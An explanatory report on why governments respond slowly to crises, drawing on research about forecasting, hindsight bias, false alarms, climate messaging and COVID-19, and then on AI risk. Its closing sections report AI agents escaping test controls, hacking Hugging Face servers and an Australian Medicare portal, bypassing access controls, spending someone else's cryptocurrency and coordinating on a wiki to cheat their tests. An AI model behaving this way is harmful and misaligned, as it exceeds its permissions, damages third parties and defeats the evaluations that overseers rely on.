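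The participants who worked through the steps were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. A short reminder that cases were doubling had a similar effect in the second study. The paper gives only p-values for these changes in support (0.024 and 0.019), so the changes were unlikely to be due to chance but may have been small. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that explaining exponential growth increased approval of restrictions.

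These participants answered immediately after the lesson and had nothing to lose by supporting a lockdown in a survey. Still, a voter who makes this mistake will think that a few hundred cases leave plenty of time, and a minister might think so too. Correcting the mistake could therefore make early restrictions easier to justify and less risky to propose.

### Climate beliefs and support for policy

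Larger experiments on climate change have been less encouraging. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told thousands of people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. It measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation.

| What the message was meant to change | Effect (d) | Share of the control group below the average person who read it |
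|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68 percent |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54 percent |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 percent |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 percent |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 percent |

The percentages in the last column assume that answers follow a bell curve. With no effect at all, each would be 50 percent.

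The message corrected people's beliefs about the fact it addressed but had almost no effect on their views about policy. It didn't backfire among people on the political right, who corrected their estimates slightly more than people on the left because they started further from the truth.

These results could mean that people's views on policy depend on their interests and values, so facts hardly affect them, but the correction may also have been too small to matter. Participants had already guessed, on average, that 85 percent of scientists agreed, and someone who opposes a carbon tax at 85 percent agreement is unlikely to change their mind on learning that the figure is 97. The samples, recruited online, were also unusually well educated. A larger correction, given to people who knew less, might have had more effect on policy support.

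Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 approaches with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change seem closer to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Making people feel negative emotions about climate change increased their willingness to share information on social media by 12.1 percentage points.

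Participants could also search pages of numbers for particular combinations, a dull task, and the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each page completed. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. The approaches that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, five approaches seemed to increase tree planting.

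Another tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, identified some more effective strategies. However, it found that telling people their carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although the EPA and the World Wildlife Fund both promote this approach.

These experiments mostly told people about the problem. *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, examined beliefs about the remedy in a survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. Support depended mainly on people's beliefs about whether a policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poor households, and what it would cost their own household.

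In terms of the threshold model, people's beliefs about C and L may hold back climate policy more than their beliefs about p. This partly reconciles the two views. People may doubt the science because they dislike a carbon tax, as Campbell and Kay found, but some of them dislike the tax because they are mistaken about what it would do. Others correctly believe that it would cost them money, and a video would not change that.

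Fact-checks of politicians show a similar gap between beliefs and choices. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues gave Americans corrections to claims that Donald Trump made in his 2016 convention speech and in a debate. Some participants read an article that corrected his description of crime as rising in the convention speech and included an objection from his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. According to *Reason*, the average score for perceived crime among Trump's supporters fell from 4.17 to 3.62. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

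That need not mean they ignored the correction. One fact is rarely enough to decide a vote, and a voter who likes a candidate's positions on taxes and immigration has little reason to abandon him over a false claim about crime. In a later study of false claims about fraud in the 2020 election, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues also found that fact-checks changed the views of Trump's supporters, so partisans evidently can learn unwelcome facts.

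### Misjudging what other people want

People can also be wrong about what others are willing to do. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more to fight global warming, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to help. But on average, people guessed that only 43 percent of others in their country would give that much.

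This mistake could stop people from coordinating even when all of them are willing to pay. It could also deter politicians. A minister who expects voters to punish a policy that most of them want will overestimate c, her personal cost of acting. An accurate opinion poll could end her delay, even though it looks like an incentive problem.

The gap may exaggerate the mistake, though. People can say yes in a survey without paying anything, and the French fuel tax protests suggest that fewer would agree to a real charge. The share who would accept one may be closer to the guess of 43 percent than to 69 percent. One of the 11 approaches in the 63-country tournament corrected this kind of misperception, but an increase in tree planting appeared only after the adjustment for time.

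Two experiments tested whether legislators respond to better information about voters' opinions. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who were sent the results voted more in line with their constituents' opinions than the others did. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2022) offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of local opinion on several issues, but only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

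The New Mexico results concerned a vote the legislators were about to cast, which probably made the results more useful to them than a general summary. Most legislators who ignored the summary were turning down free information, but busy people ignore many emails, so this is weak evidence of strategic ignorance.

### Mayors, cities and research

The clearest experiment on government policy took place in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the mayors of 1,818 towns who were attending a national convention. They invited about half of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers, which had increased tax payments in several trials. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their towns were sending the letters.

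In the group that received no invitation, 32 percent of towns were using the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by 10 percentage points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so this effect implies that the invitations led to only about four more towns using the letters for every hundred mayors invited.

Learning about the research therefore changed what some governments did, and mayors who could not run for re-election responded about as much as those who could. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters cost little and brought in money, so mayors had good reason to send them once they believed the letters worked. A lack of information was the main obstacle for some of these mayors, but it would probably matter less for a policy that their supporters opposed.

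In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian officials the results of research on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up about $36 worth of lottery tickets to see them, and they changed their beliefs more when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

American cities are a useful contrast because they ran the research themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities had tested small changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the new version in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence only weakly predicted which ones. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) points out that they adopted 25 percent of the versions that had seemed to make things worse.

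Ignorance is a poor explanation here, since the cities had taken part in the trials. Opposition from powerful interests is a poor one too, since rewording a message to residents is unlikely to provoke it. Money was not the main problem either, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Academics and practitioners had expected the evidence to have more effect than it did.

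The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested the change in a message it already sent. If a city improves the wording of its annual tax notice for a trial, the new wording can stay in next year's notice. But if the trial used a new letter, somebody has to decide to keep sending it, and often nobody does.

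## Warnings before crises and the distortions of hindsight

People who blame slow responses on bad reasoning often point to warnings that leaders ignored. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, told central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that fund managers had strong reasons to take hidden risks of rare but severe losses. He warned that banks might stop trusting one another and that a full-blown crisis could follow. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided". After the 2008 crash, the economist Dirk Bezemer (2009) listed a dozen people who had publicly predicted it.

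There were also warnings before the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill about three months later.

These warnings show that both disasters were imaginable, but not that leaders should have expected either one when it came. Suppose 1,000 commentators each predict a crash in a random 10 percent of years. Whenever a crash happens, about 100 of them will have predicted it by chance.

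Bezemer tried to exclude lucky guesses by requiring each person to have explained their reasoning, given some idea of the timing, and linked the housing market to a wider recession. But he started with people who had been right, and did not count those who had predicted, with equally careful reasoning, crashes that never came. Peter Schiff, an investor on his list, later predicted that the Federal Reserve's response would cause very high inflation, which did not arrive in the following decade.

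The board warned about pandemics without giving a date or annual probability. Its warning would have been about as true in 1999 as in 2019, so it was a good reason to maintain laboratories and stockpiles but no help in deciding what to do about a few dozen pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

Rajan's warning was more useful because he explained how the danger arose and suggested making managers leave some of their pay invested in the funds they ran. People could consider that proposal without knowing when the crash would come. But the central bankers in the room had heard him, so ignorance doesn't explain why they did little. The risk he described also came from bad incentives.

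### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured how much people's judgments change once they know what happened. Students in Israel read about an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students were not told the outcome. The others read the same passage with one of the four outcomes added as if it were true.

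In one group, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those told the British had won gave them 57 percent. Students told the Gurkhas had won also rated a Gurkha victory as more likely than students who did not know the outcome did. Learning an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won put more weight on a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

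Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. The average gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess what uninformed students had said. Members of an inquiry face much the same task when they judge what a minister should have foreseen.

The size of the bias is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. One of the failed attempts, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 review of 95 studies found an average of about 0.39, so the bias is probably real but moderate.

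Even moderate hindsight bias can change how a decision is judged. In the original experiments, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. A risk that looked like 10 percent beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9, would then look like 2 to 9, or 18 percent. An official whose threshold for acting was 15 percent was right to wait at 10 percent but would look negligent afterwards. But a risk of 1 percent would still look like only 2 percent, so hindsight bias of this size can't make a remote danger seem obvious.

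People's loyalties can also affect what they remember. *Learning from the past* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes research finding that hostility between vaccinated and unvaccinated people distorted their memories of the pandemic, which makes it harder for a country to agree on what went wrong.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar problem in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. One message asked the consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored. In hindsight it looks like preparation for an air raid, but Japan was also collecting information about other ports, and many signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii expected sabotage, so he had aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which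 also left them more vulnerable to bombing.

Wohlstetter called the relevant clues signals and the irrelevant ones noise. In a passage quoted by Fischhoff, she wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The officers in 1941 had more information than they could interpret, and collecting more might have added as much noise as signal.

### Why a famous prediction can be a bad sign

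Governments that can't interpret every clue themselves have reason to be careful about relying on whoever foresaw the last crisis, because correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. In the newspaper's surveys, forecasters who were right about extreme events tended to be less accurate overall.

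NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme events. Such events are rare and most evidence for them is misleading, so a sensible forecaster who sees one alarming statistic adjusts her forecast slightly, while a rash one predicts a crash. The rash forecaster will be wrong most of the time, but when a crash does come, he is the one who predicted it.

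This is a reason to check a forecaster's whole record, not to dismiss everyone who was right about 2008. The economists in the surveys also gave single figures for things like growth and interest rates. Someone who says a crash is 10 percent likely is making a different kind of claim, and may be well calibrated even if most crashes she worries about never happen.

### When to act on an alarm that is usually false

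Suppose a crisis occurs in 2 percent of years. An expert sounds the alarm in 80 percent of the years with a crisis and in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No crisis | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The expert catches four out of five crises, but a crisis follows only 16 of her 114 alarms, or about 14 percent, because quiet years are much more common than crisis years.

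Her alarms are still valuable. Each one raises the estimated probability of a crisis from 2 percent to 14 percent, so a government should act on it if its threshold for acting is below 14 percent. If precautions cost 5 and would prevent a loss of 100, acting on every alarm costs 570 over the 1,000 years and saves 1,600. Taking the same precautions every year would cost 5,000 and save 2,000, which is worse than doing nothing. But if precautions cost 20, acting on every alarm would cost 2,280 and save 1,600, so the government should ignore her unless it can find better evidence or a cheaper precaution.

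A minister who follows the right policy will therefore look foolish most of the time, and even a crisis he prevents may look like a false alarm.

In early 1976 American officials faced a choice of this kind. A new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and over 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme. The virus had not spread beyond the army base. For every 100,000 people vaccinated, the vaccine had caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people and occasionally kills them. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, lost his job a few weeks after the suspension.

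Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for numbers. Even 2 percent might have justified a vaccination programme. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans, so a 2 percent chance of another like it meant 2,000 expected deaths. A vaccine that prevented a tenth of those would have saved 200 lives on average, compared with a few dozen deaths from the side effect.

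However, the officials had a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until somebody found a second outbreak. That would have delayed protection if the virus had spread quickly, but it would have avoided nearly all the harm from a false alarm. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for treating production and vaccination as a single decision.

False alarms also make people slower to respond next time. Israel called up reservists in the spring of 1973 when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. No war came, and in October the Israeli government hesitated and mobilised only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. European governments may have learned a similar lesson from the mild influenza pandemic of 2009. According to *COVID-19*, an article on cognitive biases in the coronavirus pandemic, critics accused many Western authorities of overreacting in 2009.

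The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst ones usually came more from the leaders who received warnings than from the people who collected or analysed the information. Each of the usual reforms also has a drawback. More sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, and leaders stop taking an official devil's advocate seriously because they know disagreeing is her job. If Betts is right, we should expect some late responses even from governments with sound beliefs and good incentives. His argument is less persuasive for dangers like COVID-19, which developed over weeks in public view, than for an enemy trying to hide its plans.

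### What forecasters thought in early 2020

Forecasts recorded at the time avoid hindsight bias, because nobody can revise them after learning what happened. Several groups made such forecasts in the first months of the pandemic.

Some of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 were on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. In Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), which closed on 10 February, 73 forecasters gave a combined 79 percent chance of more than 100,000 infections worldwide before 2021. China had already confirmed about 40,000 cases, so the forecast was sensible but not remarkable. "More than 100,000" was the highest category, so the answers don't show whether these forecasters expected 200,000 infections or 200 million.

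A later Metaculus question, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), allowed answers of up to a billion. The median forecast was 331 million when the question closed on 28 March, but by then much of Europe was in lockdown.

The best-known forecast came from the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had selected for their excellent records in earlier tournaments. On 20 February they gave a 3 percent chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), had opened on 28 January with "more than 200,000" as its highest option.

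The 3 percent estimate is easier to defend than it looks. On 20 February there were about 75,000 confirmed cases in China, where growth had slowed sharply, and only about 1,000 elsewhere. For the total to pass 200,000, confirmed cases outside China had to reach about 120,000 in 29 days, doubling roughly every four days, and countries had to test enough people to find them. A forecaster could doubt that both would happen in time and still expect a terrible pandemic by the summer.

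According to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, the superforecasters saw no reason to revise their 3 percent estimate two weeks later, which is harder to defend. By 5 March there were nearly 15,000 confirmed cases outside China, so the total had been doubling in less than four days. Even slightly slower growth would bring it to 120,000 by 20 March. Governments might have slowed the spread in time, but given the evidence in the daily reports, 3 percent was far too low.

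Specialists did not do much better at first. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American experts in modelling infectious disease every week from 18 February 2020, with about 19 taking part each time. In the first four surveys, the experts' combined median forecast of confirmed cases by the end of the week was on average 51 percent too low. McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19* shows that one question in the first survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April, a date by which it had well over 100,000.

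But the same experts were much better at expressing their uncertainty. Their combined 90 percent ranges contained the true number of cases in all 13 surveys. On 16 March they gave a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year, and the actual number was about 337,000. A government that read only the median would have been too optimistic and missed that the experts considered a catastrophe about as likely as not. By the time of that forecast, though, the United States was already announcing national distancing guidelines.

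Some experts were more alarmed earlier. By 3 March, infectious disease experts were projecting a pandemic possibly as bad as that of 1957, according to The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S* (2020). Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, complained in CIDRAP's *I think it's pretty clear we're in a pandemic* that the World Health Organization was resisting the word "pandemic", which it did not adopt until 11 March.

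Forecasts remained too low in April 2020. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The experts also gave ranges they thought had a 75 percent chance of being right, but only 36 percent of these ranges contained the true number.

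Optimism can't explain both these errors and those in forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which often erred in the opposite direction. Shefrin (2020), in *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, blames unrealistic optimism, overconfidence and groupthink, among other things, for the COVID-19 errors. But Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts in which four of the seven best-case scenarios still predicted more deaths than occurred. In both epidemics, forecasters had poor data and did not know how quickly people would change their behaviour.

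### Did people ignore a 10 percent risk?

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex in April 2020, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that treating "probably not" as "no" was a bigger problem than bad forecasts. He accepted that the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February, since the superforecasters missed it and share prices were near record highs. But he thought a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster should have been enough to justify tough measures, whereas journalists and the experts they quoted waited for proof.

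He illustrates the mistake with a survey in which two groups gave similar odds that cryonics would work but made opposite decisions about it. Cryonics is the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave it a 12 percent chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in it gave 15 percent.

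Alexander also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who in February 2020 urged people to prepare for COVID-19. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases, but only about 30,000 occurred. He thinks she was right to warn people both times, because both risks were large enough to deserve a response.

British officials fit his description fairly well, since they put the worst case at 10 percent in January and did little. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson fits it too. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, he recalls telling a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By the second half of the month he accepted that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to act as if he believed it. He had no bureaucratic or electoral interests to protect, but he says that fear of ridicule held him back. One reader replied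 that in March he had calculated 3 million American deaths, found the number too crazy, and publicly predicted 30,000.

The reader's story also shows that we rarely know what probability people had in mind, which is a problem for Alexander's argument. He asks journalists whether they would have dared to put the chance of a catastrophe below 10 or 20 percent, but he doesn't show that experts thought it was that likely. The one forecast he quotes from February, 3 percent, was about the number of cases reported by a certain day. He also suggests that the people who raised the alarm early gave no higher probability than the experts did, but offers no estimates from them. Another of Aaronson's readers asked how many similar contrarians had been wrong, and the same question applies to Bezemer's list.

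*A failure of prediction*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the pandemic was predictable. It points out that humanity has almost never controlled a respiratory virus that spreads between people, so the defeat of SARS was a poor reason for confidence. On 4 February the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that China was detecting only one case in ten and other countries one in four. If so, many infected travellers had already passed through airports unnoticed.

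Whether better predictions would have mattered depends on the precaution. If buying tests and protective equipment costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 2 percent, so even a forecaster who put that chance at only 3 percent should have supported it. Alexander is right about precautions like these. Closing schools and businesses is far more expensive. If the threshold for closing them is 10 percent, a government should refuse when the forecast is 3 percent and agree when it is 20 percent, so the decision depends on how good the forecast is. In February, Alexander would have advised stopping large gatherings, a precaution somewhere between these two.

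Alexander mostly describes people who never compare the downsides of a precaution with the risk, and learning about probability might help them. But an official who remembers Sencer's dismissal may understand that comparison and still prefer to wait.

### Looking for action decades ahead

Some dangers require work to start many years before they are in the news. The research group AI Impacts searched history for people who had managed this, to learn whether early work on the risks of artificial intelligence was likely to succeed. Its model case in *Examples of early action on risks* is the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep the patent secret because of its possible use in bombs. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, and most physicists took little interest in the danger.

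AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covered 20 more leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it on criteria such as how far ahead people acted, how complicated a prediction they needed, and how little they could learn from trial and error. None was a clear example of prescient action, and none scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24 out of 10, though the researcher thought six deserved further study.

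The closest, with a score of 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Doctors had reported resistant bacteria by the early 1940s, although AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to penicillin to more than 20 years after his warning. Fleming was therefore describing a problem that had already begun, so his warning is a weaker example than its score suggests.

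Other cases failed for different reasons. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol responded to harm that was already happening. Programmers could fix the year 2000 computer bug fairly late. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famines that did not occur, so acting early on it could have done harm. In nearly every case, people had more chances to learn as they went than the researcher had expected. Even those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes.

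The survey spent half an hour on each case, which is too little to show that successful early action is rare. It also can't show whether it found so few examples because people seldom try to prevent distant dangers or because they try and fail. If someone did prevent a disaster decades in advance, historians may never have noticed, because there was no disaster to investigate.

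## How the evidence on AI risk differs from the evidence in past crises

Past crises are a good guide to how governments will handle artificial intelligence only if the evidence about AI resembles the evidence officials had then. AI safety researchers were arguing about this in the first months of the pandemic.

### Does COVID-19 predict the response to AI?

Victoria Krakovna started the argument with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the world gradually. By one common definition, world output would double over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, before it ever doubled in one. Although this growth is fast, a slow takeoff would give societies a chance to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

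Krakovna pointed out that most governments had wasted the same chances during COVID-19. They did not apply the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning but did not use it to stock up on protective equipment. As late as March, many people dismissed the virus as "just like the flu", and those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking.

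Rohin Shah replied that he expected governments to have years to deal with AI. Most had taken about two months to act on the virus, which was too slow for an epidemic. He also thought the causes of misalignment, in which an AI system does things its developers did not want, would stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Researchers could therefore find the causes in weak systems and prevent the failures in strong ones.

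Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, and showing that it was worse than flu took careful analysis, whereas the effects of gradually improving AI would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna agreed that the response in early 2020 was a better model for AI that arrives within months, but she thought the poor preparation in earlier years was a fair model for a slow takeoff. She also doubted that familiarity with AI would alarm people, since someone whose household robot had never tried to take over the world might conclude that the worry was overblown.

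By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, so Barnett was right that it is easy to see. But some of the most worrying behaviour came from systems the public could not see. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped OpenAI's controls during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

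Shah's point about causes has also held up. One of his examples was a boat-racing game in which an AI system might circle to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat in a similar way, because the scoring program rewarded them whenever it missed the cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If so, researchers had known about this kind of failure for years but still had not prevented it by the time agents could break into other companies.

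This supports Krakovna's pessimism about warning signs. But she later noted that governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, a fairly simple precaution it could have taken earlier.

*Hinges and crises* (2022), by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, argues that the pandemic's lessons apply to AI if the crisis lasts weeks or years, governments have a role, the risk is at least partly visible, and the public is involved. These conditions roughly hold so far, but they would not for a system that became uncontrollable within hours.

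### Comparing the evidence

The table compares what officials could have known before each kind of catastrophe.

| | Pandemics | Financial crises | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events to count | Four influenza pandemics from 1918 to 2009, plus SARS and MERS | Many | No earlier case caused by people | None |
| Theory with tested forecasts | Good on growth, poor on behaviour | Poor on timing | Strong | Trends in capability, but no tested theory of harm |
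| Expert agreement | Within weeks | Little before the crash | Strong by the 2000s | On many current failures, but not on catastrophe |
| Visible harm beforehand | Deaths abroad | Mortgage losses | Gradual warming | Fraud, cyberattacks and escaped agents |
| Speed | Days | Months, then days | Decades | Months to years |
| Who holds the data | Hospitals and governments | Banks and their supervisors | Mostly public | Mostly AI companies |

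Four influenza pandemics in roughly a century suggest a risk of about 4 percent a year. No such calculation is possible for AI. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT came out, but the chance of this would be about 5 percent even if the annual risk were 53 percent. The risk also changes as companies build more capable systems, which makes the absence of a catastrophe so far even weaker evidence that future risk is low.

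A good theory can make up for a lack of past events, as physics did for climate change. Forecasting harm from AI requires estimates of how quickly AI systems will improve and how much harm a given level of ability would cause. Banks' forecasts of foreclosures similarly required estimates of how house prices would change and how many foreclosures a given change would cause. Lehman's analysts did well on the second estimate but badly on the first.

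For AI, there is some evidence on the first part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks therefore at least tripled in a year, which means it doubled in less than eight months. Agents have since completed much longer tasks. But the report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

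The second part is harder because nobody can convert an AI agent's ability to write software into a probability of disaster, whereas climate scientists can estimate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Bengio and colleagues rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for risks that have not yet appeared, but the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses is now robust.

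The evidence on AI risk has one advantage over the evidence from past crises, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

AI is also causing more visible harm than it was a few years ago. In February 2026, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot for us and the world", according to IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. But people can reasonably disagree about what such incidents show. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of OpenAI's incidents. On that view, companies need better security, and the incidents are weak evidence that more capable systems will escape human control.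 Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both weak security and capabilities that had grown faster than the company expected.

AI capabilities grow far more slowly than infections did in March 2020, but the evidence also takes longer to collect. The February report covered research published before December 2025, and the July breach came five months after the report appeared. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the report, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun publishing updates between editions for this reason.

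### Three months to tell Canberra

The companies that build advanced AI systems hold most of the evidence about what those systems do in testing, and a breach in Australia shows how slowly such evidence can reach a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, used for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office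 nine days after the email was sent.

The delay lasted 92 days. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not. The last nine days were a delay within the government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period. A duty to report would have shortened the second, whether OpenAI was reluctant to tell Australia or was still checking what had happened. The last period came from limited institutional capacity.

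OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What companies disclose

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most had happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. The four cases it added that week were all from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

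These disclosures went beyond what American law required, but OpenAI was less open about another case. Its agents had spent about two months on a little-used German programming wiki, swapping advice on how to cheat in their tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

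Suppressing bad news inside a company resembles what happened in Wuhan, but outsiders also have trouble checking what companies publish voluntarily. OpenAI set the terms when it invited three researchers from two AI safety nonprofits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The researchers had a few days at its offices and could examine roughly one week of events. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said such groups depend on the companies' goodwill for future access.

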